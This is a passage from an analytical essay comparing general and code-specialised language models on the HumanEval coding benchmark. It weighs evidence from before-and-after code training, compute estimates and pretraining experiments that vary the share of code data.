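But PaLM-Coder was no longer a strong competitor. In the same table, Almazrouei and colleagues list the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama at 48.8%, which is 13.4 points above Falcon with less than a fifth of the parameters. That lead is about two and a half standard errors, even by the unpaired method. The smallest Code Llama, with 7 billion parameters, scored 33.5%, less than two points below Falcon.

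How Falcon-180B compares with StarCoder depends on the StarCoder version and the prompt. Almazrouei and colleagues give StarCoder's score as 30.4%, but Rozière and colleagues list that figure for StarCoderBase, the version before training on an extra 35 billion tokens of Python. They report 33.6% for the version with the extra Python, or 40.8% with a special prompt. Falcon-180B scores five points higher than StarCoderBase and two points higher than the version with the extra Python, but five points lower than that version with the special prompt.

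Using a similar table, Li and colleagues instead emphasised that StarCoder outscored PaLM, LaMDA and LLaMA despite being much smaller. General models did match the scores of some code-specialised models, but they needed many more parameters to do so.

The closest match is between Llama 2 70B, at 30.5%, and StarCoderBase, at 30.4%. Their scores were also close on versions of the problems in six other programming languages, where Llama 2 70B averaged 24.4% and StarCoderBase 25.0%. On MBPP, StarCoderBase scored somewhat higher, at 49.0% against 45.4%.

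### Why large general models did better with 100 attempts

PaLM and the largest LLaMA model had a lower pass@1 than Codex 12B but a higher pass@100: 76.2% and 79.3%, against 72.3% for Codex. Those two leads could be chance, since the standard error of each gap is up to almost five points. A similar difference appears across a range of scores, however, when Codex models are set beside general models with about the same pass@1:

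| Codex model | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | General model | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300M | 13.2% | 36.3% | LaMDA 137B | 14.0% | 47.3% |
| 679M | 16.2% | 41.0% | LLaMA 13B | 15.8% | 52.5% |
| 2.5B | 21.4% | 59.5% | LLaMA 33B | 21.7% | 70.7% |
| 12B | 28.8% | 72.3% | Llama 2 70B | 30.5% | 87.0% |

In each pair, the general model scores 11 to 15 points higher at pass@100. Even a small chance of solving a problem raises a model's pass@100 score, so the general models must have had at least a small chance on more of the problems.

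Size could explain this. A very large model may be able to solve more kinds of problem but be unreliable on the first attempt, because its training covered many kinds of text and programming styles. A small model trained on Python may write familiar functions consistently but almost never solve other problems. The general models in the table are about six to several hundred times as large as the Codex models beside them, so we can't use these pairs to separate the effects of general training and size.

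The result for Code Llama 7B suggests that neither is the whole explanation. The model is specialised and smaller than the largest Codex model, but its pass@100 is 85.9%, almost the same as that of Llama 2 70B. It started from Llama 2, which had been pretrained on two trillion tokens of broad data, compared with roughly 300 billion for Codex. Broad pretraining may widen the range of problems a model can sometimes solve, and further training on code may make it more reliable.

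Leaked solutions are another possible explanation. OpenAI collected Codex's training data in May 2020, before HumanEval existed, but later models could have been trained on some of the answers. A model that has partly memorised a solution is more likely to produce it in 100 attempts than in one.

GPT-J's results fit both explanations. Its training was relatively short, its data also predates HumanEval, and its pass@100 was only 27.7%, no higher than expected from a Codex model with the same pass@1.

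### How much code the general models had

Code made up 3% of Falcon-180B's 3,500 billion training tokens, which is 105 billion tokens. Almazrouei and colleagues' breakdown by source gives 115 billion tokens of GitHub code. OpenAI fine-tuned Codex, the specialised model that first scored above 20% on HumanEval, on 100 billion tokens, so Falcon-180B was trained on at least as much code.

Even 115 billion is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out code in other sources. Another 168 billion of Falcon's tokens came from online conversations, including those on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. LLaMA's training data included 28 billion tokens (2% of the total) from Stack Exchange and 63 billion from GitHub.

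Falcon compares more favourably with Codex when only Python data is counted. Codex's fine-tuning data was all Python, whereas Falcon's GitHub data included other languages. Almazrouei and colleagues don't report the Python share, but it was about 6% in The Stack and 13% in GPT-J's GitHub training data. At those rates, Falcon would have had between 7 and 15 billion Python tokens. It scored 6.6 points more than the largest Codex model with perhaps a tenth as much Python data, but it also had 15 times as many parameters.

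Llama 2 70B is better evidence that a general model can match a specialist despite training on little code. It scored the same as StarCoderBase but trained on 80 billion code tokens, about a twelfth as many. Code was also a smaller share of its training data. It made up for the difference with more than four times as many parameters and twice as many training tokens overall.

None of the general base models in the table scores close to Code Llama 34B, which was trained on about 505 billion code tokens. So the general models could match the specialists of 2021 and 2022, and some from early 2023, but not the best one available by the end of 2023.

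### What the general models cost to train

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and it combines a model's size with the amount of data. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, needs 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is the training budget Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

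GPT-J and the Codex model with 300 million parameters had similar scores, 11.6% and 13.2%. Their estimated compute differs greatly, and the size of the difference depends on which tokens are included:

| Tokens included | GPT-J | Codex 300M | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, with Codex's GPT-3 pretraining | 1.4 × 10²² | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 20 |
| All, without Codex's GPT-3 pretraining | 1.4 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 80 |
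| Code only | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 6 |
| Python only | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.8 |

There is a case for leaving the GPT-3 pretraining out of the ratio. Chen and colleagues expected it to help Codex, because the prompts are partly in English. To their surprise, models that started from GPT-3 learned faster but did no better than those trained from scratch. They suggest that the Python dataset may have been so large that the starting point no longer mattered. A Codex trained from scratch would have needed more steps to reach the same score, so the true ratio for an equally good specialist is probably between 20 and 80.

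The last row is more surprising. GPT-J used about as much compute on Python as Codex did, and the two models had similar scores. PolyCoder fits this pattern too. By the same calculation, its Python compute and score both fall between those of the Codex models with 42 and 85 million parameters. GPT-Neo's score also falls between theirs, but its Python compute is slightly higher than either's.

Compute spent on Python does not alone determine a model's score. The larger CodeParrot model used more of it than the 300-million-parameter Codex but scored lower, at 3.6%. The pattern also rests on only a few models, all of which scored below 15%, so it does not show that the rest of a general model's training contributes nothing to its score.

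The later models differ similarly in compute. Training Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Training Code Llama 34B took less than a seventh as many, about 5.1 × 10²³ including the original training of Llama 2, and it scored 13 points higher. Falcon also takes more compute to run, because the compute needed to generate each token rises with the number of parameters.

A general model of this period was a very inefficient choice for someone who only wanted Python functions. But Falcon also learned to answer questions and write prose during training, and a company that needed a general model anyway got its programming ability at little extra cost.

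### General models with much more code

Almazrouei and colleagues regretted training on so little code. Their supply was limited when training began, and by the time they had better ways to collect it, they could have raised its share to 10–30%. In their small-scale experiments, a limited amount of code had not much harmed performance in English. They recommended far more code for future models, partly because chatbots may need to write programs to answer questions or use other software.

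Meta did this with Llama 3, a general model family first released in April 2024. In its launch announcement, Meta (2024) said that the training dataset was seven times as large as Llama 2's and included "four times more code". That figure matches the increase in code's share of the dataset, which roughly quadrupled to 17%. Because the dataset also grew, the number of code tokens rose by a factor of 33, from 80 billion to about 2,650 billion.

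Llama 3 was trained on more code tokens than either of the specialised models StarCoderBase and Code Llama 34B. It had more than two and a half times as many code tokens as StarCoderBase had training tokens of any kind, and about five times as many code tokens as Code Llama 34B.

Meta's researchers chose the mixture of training data by training small models on different mixtures, using the results to predict how a large model would perform, and testing the most promising mixture on a larger model. They also built classifiers to find web pages containing code or mathematical reasoning. Near the end of training, they gave extra weight to high-quality code and mathematics because they had found this could improve results on important benchmarks.

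*Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (Szalontai, Szalay and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3 at 62.2% with 8 billion parameters and 81.7% with 70 billion, and concludes that it is better at generating code than every other open model. These scores almost certainly belong to the instruction-tuned versions, so comparing them with the base models above would be misleading. Instruction tuning raised the score of the specialised 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder from 49.4% to 78.6%.

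A comparison with other instruction-tuned models is less one-sided:

| Instruction-tuned model | Kind | Parameters | Pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | general | 8B | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | code-specialised | 1.3B | 65.2% |
| Code Llama | code-specialised | 70B | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | code-specialised | 6.7B | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | code-specialised | 33B | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 | general | 70B | 81.7% |

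The larger Llama 3 model has the highest score, but it leads a specialist half its size by only 2.4 points, or four problems. The smaller Llama 3 model scores 16 points below a specialist of similar size and slightly below one with less than a sixth of its parameters. General models had caught up with the best open specialists, but they needed more parameters to reach similar scores.

Earlier, in 2023, OpenAI reported that its general models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 48.1% and 67.0%. Only one Code Llama model, the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter version, scored higher than GPT-4, by less than a percentage point. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter models months after the smaller ones.

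In July 2024, Meta reported HumanEval scores of 89.0% for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, 90.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 92.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2025, GPT-5 scored about 95%, which leaves very little room for a code-specialised model to score higher.

### Whether "natural-language-trained" still describes them

The comparison depends partly on how one classifies the GPT models. Almazrouei and colleagues classed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as code-specialised, noting that OpenAI had trained them on a large fraction of code as well as natural language. On that basis, Falcon-180B and Inflection-1 were the best general models in their 2023 table, and GPT-4 was the best specialist. If GPT-4 counts as general, as is now usual, a general model had already overtaken most specialists by 2023.

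"Natural-language-trained" is a fair description of models such as GPT-J, LLaMA and Falcon, since code from GitHub made up between 3% and 8% of their data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives that model's training data as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. The description fits those proportions, but it also suggests that Llama 3 learned to program with little exposure to code, when it was trained on 2,650 billion code tokens.

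Such models also learn from training after pretraining. Meta's researchers report that the later stage that turns Llama 3 into an assistant greatly improved its coding. A general model that has gone through such a stage may owe some of its HumanEval score to deliberate training in programming, even if code was a small part of its pretraining data.

A high HumanEval score from a model in the GPT, Claude or Gemini series shows that one model can be good at both natural language and programming, but without published figures for the amount of code in pretraining and later stages, it can't establish that training on natural language produces programming ability.

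## General models before and after further training on code

Models such as Falcon, StarCoder and GPT-4 differ in size, data, architecture and training budget, so a gap between two of their scores has many possible causes. A stronger test is to train one general model further on code and compare its HumanEval scores before and after. Both versions have the same size and architecture, and the same team often tests both, which removes many differences in how they are tested.

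The later version has also been trained on more data in total, so it might have improved even without the extra code. A control would be a copy of the general model given the same amount of further training on its original mixture of data. Without one, we can only look at how much other general models have gained from longer training. Those gains range from 7.8 points for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to 1.7 points between LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B.

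Developers often make other changes during the code stage, but these seem to matter less. Rozière and colleagues trained Code Llama to handle longer inputs, which lowered its HumanEval pass@1 by half a point on average. They also trained some models to fill gaps in the middle of a file, which changed the score by less than a point.

### CodeGen at three stages

CodeGen provides an unusually complete set of comparisons, because Nijkamp and colleagues tested four sizes of model after each of its three stages: The Pile (NL), code in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python (Multi), and Python alone (Mono). They tested all twelve models in the same way, reporting the best of three temperatures. The pass@1 scores were:

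| Parameters | NL (mostly English) | Multi (six languages) | Mono (Python) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350M | 2.1% | 6.7% | 12.8% |
| 2.7B | 6.7% | 14.5% | 23.7% |
| 6.1B | 10.4% | 18.2% | 26.1% |
| 16.1B | 14.2% | 18.3% | 29.3% |

Both code stages raised the score at every size. For the largest model, the total gain of 15 points is more than three standard errors, even by the unpaired method. The 4-point gain from its six-language stage is about one standard error and could be due to chance.

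The smallest Python model scores within 1.5 points, or two or three problems, of the largest NL model, which has 46 times as many parameters. Their pass@100 scores are also close, at 35.2% and 38.3% respectively. Judging by the batch sizes and numbers of training steps, the small model processed about 325 billion tokens over its three training stages and the large one about 700 billion in its single stage. The small model therefore used about a hundredth of the training compute.

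Longer training may explain part of the gain, since each Mono model had 86% more training than the NL model it came from, but it doesn't explain the pattern well. The two code stages had the same number of steps, and further training usually brings diminishing returns, yet the Python stage added more points than the six-language stage at every size. The gap was small at 6.1 billion parameters (8.0 points against 7.7) and large at 16.1 billion (11.0 against 4.1). HumanEval tests Python, which made up only 16% of the six-language data, so the Python stage had about six times as much relevant code.

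Codex offers a rough check on this. The smallest Mono model was trained on nearly 90 billion Python tokens and scored 12.8%. The Codex model with 300 million parameters was fine-tuned on 100 billion tokens and scored 13.2%.

The six-language stage raised the 6.1-billion-parameter model's pass@1 score from 10.4% to 18.2%, even though it made the model worse at predicting the HumanEval prompts, which are partly in English. Nijkamp and colleagues measured perplexity on these prompts, treating a low value as a sign that a model understands the request. Within each model, the problems it solved tended to have lower perplexity. But after the six-language stage, the 6.1-billion-parameter model's average perplexity rose from 2.8 to 3.8 on solved problems and from 3.7 to 4.8 on unsolved ones, so the code training didn't help by making the prompts easier to predict.

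Training on code in six programming languages may also have done little for the largest model. Nijkamp and colleagues wrote a second benchmark of 115 problems, in which the model receives English instructions one step at a time and writes part of a Python program after each. The largest model's score fell from 30.3% to 26.3% after the six-language stage, then rose to 47.3% after the Python stage. The fall could be due to chance, and the smaller models improved at both stages.

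### PaLM and Llama 2

Further training on code raised PaLM's pass@1 from 26.2% to 35.9% in PaLM-Coder. Its pass@100 rose from 76.2% to 88.4%.

Llama 2 gained more from further training on code. Rozière and colleagues trained its 7-, 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions on another 500 billion tokens, and later trained the 70-billion-parameter version on a trillion. Code made up 85% of this data, text about code 8% and general prose 7%. They also trained Python versions on a further 100 billion tokens, three quarters of them Python.

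| Parameters | Llama 2, pass@1 | Code Llama, pass@1 | Code Llama – Python, pass@1 | Llama 2, pass@100 | Code Llama, pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 12.2% | 33.5% | 38.4% | 44.4% | 85.9% |
| 13B | 20.1% | 36.0% | 43.3% | 61.2% | 89.8% |
| 34B | 22.6% | 48.8% | 53.7% | 79.5% | 93.0% |
| 70B | 30.5% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

Longer training is a much weaker explanation here than for CodeGen. The 7-billion-parameter model's code stage lengthened its training by only a quarter but increased its code tokens sixfold, from 80 billion to about 505 billion, and its score rose by 21 points. Since twice as much general training came with a gain of less than two points at this size, a quarter more would probably have added very little. The code data must have produced most of the improvement.

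After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model scored three points higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with about an eighth of the total training compute. The gap is too small to show that the smaller model was better, but it had at least caught up.

Broad pretraining can't fully explain why Code Llama 7B has a high pass@100 for its size, because Llama 2 7B had the same pretraining and reached only 44.4%. Further training on code enabled the model to solve many more problems within 100 attempts, besides making it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

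The Python stage added another 4 to 7 points, even though Code Llama had already gone through its entire Python dataset about twice. But the 34-billion-parameter model's average on versions of the problems in six other programming languages fell from 36.4% to 35.1%. Its pass@5 also fell, from 32.8% to 28.9%, on the introductory problems in APPS, which have longer and less direct descriptions. Rozière and colleagues suggest that understanding the description is often the harder part of such problems.

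### Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder

The gains were smaller for two model families that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. Alibaba trained the general family, Qwen2.5, on 18 trillion tokens. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a specialised family made by training Qwen2.5 on about 5.5 trillion more tokens, 11 times as many as most Code Llama models received in their further training. The data for the main part of Qwen2.5-Coder's further training was 70% code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics. The general models' scores come from *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

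| Parameters | Qwen2.5, base | Qwen2.5-Coder, base | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-Coder, instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 30.5% | 28.0% | 35.4% | 61.6% |
| 1.5B | 37.2% | 43.9% | 61.6% | 70.7% |
| 3B | 42.1% | 52.4% | 74.4% | 84.1% |
| 7B | 57.9% | 61.6% | 84.8% | 88.4% |
| 14B | 56.7% | 64.0% | 83.5% | 89.6% |
| 32B | 58.5% | 65.9% | 88.4% | 92.7% |

Among base models with 7 billion parameters, the Qwen specialist leads its general counterpart by 3.7 points, while Code Llama leads Llama 2 by 21.3. At about 33 billion parameters, the Qwen lead is 7.4 points and the Code Llama lead is 26.2. The standard error of a gap between two scores near 60% is up to 5.4 points, so HumanEval alone can't establish that a given Qwen specialist is better than its general counterpart. When scores are averaged across Python and translations of the problems into other programming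 languages, the specialised Qwen base models lead by 4.5 to 8 points at every size.

The general models in these pairs were also trained on a lot of code, so the gap between the two families understates the effect of such training. The Qwen team included data collected for Qwen2.5-Coder in the general model's pretraining and used the coder's instruction data to tune it. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* credits this data with much of the general model's strength in programming.

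Results from the Qwen series suggest that the gap closed quickly. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) reports a score of 46.3% for the instruction-tuned version of an older general model, Qwen1.5-7B. CodeQwen1.5-7B, a specialised model of the same size and generation, scored 83.5% in Hui and colleagues' tests, 37 points higher. The two models may not have started from the same weights, so this isn't strictly a before-and-after comparison. The next general model, Qwen2-7B, scored 79.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.8%, 3.6 points below its specialised counterpart.

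Some of the narrowing among instruction-tuned models occurs because their scores are close to the benchmark's maximum. The 32-billion-parameter general model fails 19 of the 164 problems and the specialist fails 12, so the gap is only 4.3 points even though the specialist has over a third fewer failures. The gap has also narrowed among base models, which score much further below the maximum.

In the smallest pair, the general base model scores slightly higher than the specialised one, but after instruction tuning the specialised model leads by 26 points. Extra code in pretraining can't directly explain a lead that appears only after tuning. Hui and colleagues tuned the specialised model on tens of millions of varied instruction examples, then on millions of higher-quality ones, and ran programs against tests to choose which answers to reinforce. The Qwen team tuned the general model on just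 over a million examples covering many subjects.

Base models' HumanEval scores may also be a poor measure of what the models can do. The general base models score between 56.7% and 59.1% at every size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, while their MBPP scores rise from 74.9% to 84.7% over the same range. Instruction tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter general model's HumanEval score by 27 points, which suggests that something other than a lack of programming knowledge had held down the base model's score. The base model may have had trouble with the format, for example.

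The specialised base models do worse outside programming, scoring 4 to 7 points below the general ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A developer who wants one model for many purposes may therefore prefer to add more code to the general model's training, while someone who wants a small model only for programming still has a reason to choose a specialist. In 2026, *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* still treated specialists as a separate class.

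### Whether training on language first helps a code model

All these code-specialised models started as general models, but they might have been just as good if their developers had trained them only on code from the start. Chen and colleagues found that starting Codex from GPT-3 saved time but didn't produce a better model, which suggests the same, though they published no scores for the comparison.

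Two later experiments favour starting with a general model. Rozière and colleagues trained a copy of the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens. Its final training loss (its error in predicting the next token) equalled that of the real Code Llama about halfway through, after 240 billion fewer tokens of code-stage training. The gap was also growing, whereas a head start that only saved time should have mattered less as training continued.

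The head start came from two trillion tokens of earlier training, including 80 billion tokens of code. It saved about 200 billion tokens of later training on code, more than twice the amount of code in the earlier training, which suggests that the prose helped as well. However, the loss covers all the training data, 15% of which was natural language, and a model that began as Llama 2 would naturally predict that part better. Rozière and colleagues don't give a HumanEval score for the version trained from scratch, so the effect on writing correct programs is uncertain.

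In *Stable Code Technical Report*, Pinnaparaju, Adithyan and colleagues (2024) compared a model trained from scratch with one that started from Stable LM 3B, a general model trained on 100 billion tokens of code and 3.9 trillion of other text. They compared the two at equal numbers of code tokens, counting the 100 billion from Stable LM's earlier training. The model that started from Stable LM stayed ahead throughout, and they concluded that training on natural language improves a model's ability to code.

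This experiment addresses the objection that the general model had simply seen more code. It doesn't equalise total training, because the model that started from Stable LM had also been trained on 3.9 trillion tokens of other text. It can therefore show that training on prose helps when the amount of code is fixed, but not that a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on prose.

Including its general training, Code Llama needed about 2,260 billion tokens to reach the same loss that the version trained from scratch reached with 500 billion. Starting with a general model saves a lot of training when one already exists, as Llama 2 did. Training one just to improve a code model would take far more tokens than training the code model from scratch.

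Codex's final result didn't benefit, possibly because GPT-3 had far less pretraining than Llama 2 or Stable LM and nobody had deliberately included code in its pretraining data. The Codex experiment may also have been too small or noisy to show a modest gain.

In a related experiment, Hui and colleagues varied how much prose was mixed into the code stage. They tried three mixtures for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and report that the one with 70% code did better than those with more. It did so on the average of all their tests, which include mathematics and general knowledge, scoring 55.0 against 31.3 for pure code. On their main measure of coding, however, pure code scored highest, at 49.8 against 48.3 for the 70% mixture. The prose and mathematics preserved the model's other abilities and reduced its programming ability slightly, if at all.

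The same benefit may explain why the Chinese developer DeepSeek changed how it trained its code models. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) describes the company's first DeepSeek-Coder models as trained from scratch on two trillion tokens, 87% of them code. For the second generation, DeepSeek instead trained its general model DeepSeek-V2 on another six trillion tokens, according to *SolEval* (2025). In Hui and colleagues' tests, the largest second-generation base model scored 50.0% on HumanEval, compared with 54.9% for the first generation's 33-billion-parameter model. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 50.6% against 14.4%. The two models differ in size and architecture, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the advantage of starting from a general model is much easier to see outside HumanEval.

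### Training on problems that resemble the test

The kind of code used in further training matters as well as the amount. Chen and colleagues noted that Python files on GitHub contain classes, scripts, configuration settings and stored data, most of which do not resemble HumanEval problems. They suspected that this mismatch was lowering Codex's score, and made Codex-S to test this.

For "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", OpenAI collected about 10,000 training problems from websites for programming contests and interview practice. It made another 40,000 from open-source projects by running the projects' own tests and recording each function's inputs and outputs, which became the new problems' unit tests. It then had the largest Codex model attempt every problem 100 times and discarded those the model never solved, since they were likely to be ambiguous or too hard.

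Each remaining problem was formatted like those in HumanEval, with the solution after a signature and docstring. The model learned to predict only the solution. This stage used fewer than 10 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as Codex's original fine-tuning. It raised the largest model's pass@1 from 28.8% to 37.7%, and the average gain across all model sizes was 6.5 percentage points.

The gain at pass@100 averaged 15.1 points across sizes but was only about 5 points for the largest model, which rose from 72.3% to 77.5%. The largest model may have gained less because it had less to learn from the training problems than the smaller models did. Filtering had left only problems that the largest model could already solve at least occasionally. The training seems mainly to have made it more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

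Rozière and colleagues saw a similar gain with even less data. They fine-tuned the 34-billion-parameter Python version of Code Llama on 15,000 programming examples written by a language model. Its pass@1 rose from 53.7% to 62.2%, but its pass@100 rose only from 94.7% to 95.4%. The extra training again made the model more reliable without greatly widening the range of problems it could solve, although pass@100 was already too high to rise much.

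Better data selection can also help during the main code stage. Hui and colleagues collected web pages about programming, such as tutorials and documentation, and filtered them in four rounds to keep the most useful. With the filtered data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on HumanEval and MBPP rose from 41.6% to 46.8%.

A short final stage of training does not always raise the score. Rozière and colleagues used about 5 billion tokens to tune Code Llama to follow instructions. The data included about 14,000 programming problems that their models had generated and solved, and a collection of conversations with few programming tasks. The 13-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 36.0% to 42.7%, but the 34-billion-parameter model's fell from 48.8% to 41.5%.

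## Pretraining experiments that vary the share of code

Further training on code raises a general model's HumanEval score, but it also lengthens the model's training. To separate the effect of code from that of longer training, researchers can train several models from scratch on the same number of tokens and change only the share of code. Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models this way, each on 200 billion tokens. Code from The Stack made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data, and the rest was SlimPajama text without the documents from GitHub and Stack Exchange.

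Each model has a single coding score, the average of its pass@1 on HumanEval and MBPP. The text-only model scored 0. The score rose almost linearly with the share of code, and the model trained entirely on code scored 2.6 times as high as the model trained on 25% code.

If the line had started at zero, that ratio would have been 4. The first 25% of code therefore accounted for about 38% of the full score, and each later quarter for about 20%. The curve must be steepest somewhere between 0% and 25%, but Aryabumi and colleagues trained no models in that range. Many well-known general models fall within it, including Falcon-180B with 3% code, GPT-J with 8% and Llama 3 with 17%. So the experiment shows that code in the training data matters a great deal, but not how much of the benefit comes from the first few per cent.

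### How the order of training affects the score

Aryabumi and colleagues also tried recipes with several stages. Each ended with a "cooldown", a short stage in which they gave more weight to high-quality data and gradually shrank the adjustments to the model's parameters. The cooldown data contained 32 billion tokens of text and 8 billion of code. These are the coding scores for models with 470 million parameters:

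| Recipe | First stage | Score | Second stage | Score | Score after cooldown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 400B text | 0.4% | – | – | 4.4% |
| Balanced | 200B text, 200B code | 9.0% | – | – | 8.4% |
| Balanced, then text | 100B text, 100B code | 7.8% | 180B text, 20B code | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Code, then text | 200B code | 15.5% | 180B text, 20B code | 4.1% | 7.5% |

The text-only model's 0.4% is close to zero, since solving a single HumanEval problem adds 0.3 points to the average. After the cooldown it scored 4.4%, although code still made up less than 2% of all the tokens it had processed. The code probably caused the improvement, because the "balanced, then text" model's coding score did not improve when Aryabumi and colleagues gave it a cooldown without code. But 8 billion tokens of ordinary code spread throughout training might have raised the score less, because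 the cooldown code was high-quality and came last.

They report in their summary that adding code improved coding performance 12-fold. That figure is the ratio of 4.8% to 0.4%, so it would have changed greatly if the text-only model had happened to solve one more or one fewer problem.

The last recipe in the table shows that a model can forget much of what it learned about code. The model scored 15.5% after 200 billion tokens of code, but 4.1% after another 200 billion tokens that were mostly text and one-tenth code. By then it had processed more code than the balanced model but scored less than half as much. It also did no better than the text-only model after its cooldown, although that model had processed only 8 billion tokens of code, compared with 220 billion.

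This model may have retained some of what it had learned, since it scored 7.5% after the same cooldown that brought the text-only model to 4.4%. The gap is only suggestive, because HumanEval's small size alone gives an average near 7% a standard error of about one point.

Forgetting also matters when interpreting comparisons of models before and after further training. CodeGen and Code Llama were both trained on code at the end of pretraining, so part of their advantage over the general models may come from how recently they were trained on it. A code share calculated over the whole of training doesn't reflect this order.

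The effect persisted in larger models. With 2.8 billion parameters, the two models whose second stage was mostly text scored 43% and 46% lower than the balanced one. All the coding scores were much higher at this size, and the "balanced, then text" score was about two and a half times as high.

### Models trained on no code at all

Aryabumi and colleagues' text-only data probably still contained a little code. For a stricter test, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no programming languages. Some later text got past their filters, and the model can state a few facts about the Second World War.

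This model and smaller ones of the same kind made 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, with some Python functions in the prompt as examples. All the correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to one of the examples. In one problem, the prompt contains a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the task is to write a function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

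Models with the same architecture did far better when Levine and colleagues trained them on modern web text, which includes some code. The models trained on old text improved only slowly with size. A model trained on text alone can therefore score slightly above zero if it has examples to imitate and many attempts. General models such as PaLM and Falcon have much higher pass@1 scores, so they must owe most of their programming ability to the code in their data.

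Many small models solve none of HumanEval's problems, though they may still have made some progress. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) therefore measured how well models predict the text of the reference solutions. They assumed that the part of the error that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens. β was 0.45 for models trained on the full version of Dolma, an open collection of text and code, and 0.18 for models trained on Dolma without its code. Doubling the data would thus remove 27% of this error with code and 12% without it.

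A text-only model gets better at predicting Python, but its pass@1 can stay near zero because a program needs many correct tokens in a row. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens and only one wording works. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% will write the whole program about 0.5% of the time, and one that gives each 95% will succeed about 8% of the time.

Hamidieh and colleagues also fitted a broader formula to 52 existing models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. The total number of tokens explained 41% of the variation in their HumanEval results, while a formula that included the data mixture explained 92%. Mathematical data had an even larger estimated effect than code. However, these are associations between models that differ in many ways, and the available mixtures vary too little to separate the effect of each type of data reliably.

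### Replacing text with code, or adding code to text

In the six-model experiment, every extra token of code took the place of a token of text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, call this a competitive design and compare it with an additive one, in which the amount of text stays the same:

| Design | Code share | Text tokens | Code tokens | Total |
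| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either | 0% | 132B | 0 | 132B |
| Competitive | 50% | 66B | 66B | 132B |
| Competitive | 90% | 13B | 119B | 132B |
| Additive | 50% | 132B | 132B | 264B |

A competitive design keeps the total amount of training constant, but a model trained on 90% code sees little English. Petty and colleagues warn that such a model may understand prompts poorly, which could hurt it even on programming tasks. An additive design avoids this problem, but the models with more code also train for longer, so they trained text-only models on the same total amounts of data for comparison. Their experiments provide no HumanEval scores because they left out coding tasks to study how code affects other abilities.

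Aryabumi and colleagues' results suggest that training without separate English text did not seriously hurt performance on HumanEval and MBPP. Their best coding model was trained without any separate text, and comments in the code may have taught it enough English to understand short task descriptions.

The additive design is closer to what developers of general models do. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta greatly increased the amount of code and also increased the amount of other text. A developer doing this wants to know whether adding code helps when no other text is removed.

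For someone building a code model, the recipe table contains one comparison that tests adding text to a fixed amount of code. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code scored 15.5%, while one trained on 200 billion tokens of code mixed with 200 billion of text scored 9.0%, despite training on twice as many tokens.

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of pure code. They then repeated the whole set twice, keeping the amounts of code the same and adding text, which made up 30% of the data in one set and 70% in the other. They measured how well each model predicted code from a private collection of production software.

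According to the fitted curves, text helps very small models that have little code to learn from. At 0.94 billion parameters, pure code was better at every amount of data. The clearest benefit from text appears at 32 million parameters, but the smallest model trained had 200 million, so that result is an extrapolation.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on Stable Code and Code Llama, in which earlier training on a general mixture helped a code model. The order of training could explain the difference, since those models were trained on text first and code last, whereas Luo and colleagues mixed the two throughout. The private code may also contain fewer English descriptions than HumanEval, which would make knowledge of English less useful in their test.

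### Whether the straight line would continue in larger models

Aryabumi and colleagues found similar patterns at 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and expect their findings to hold for larger models and longer training. This is reasonable for the general finding that code improves coding scores, but the straight-line trend is less likely to hold for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

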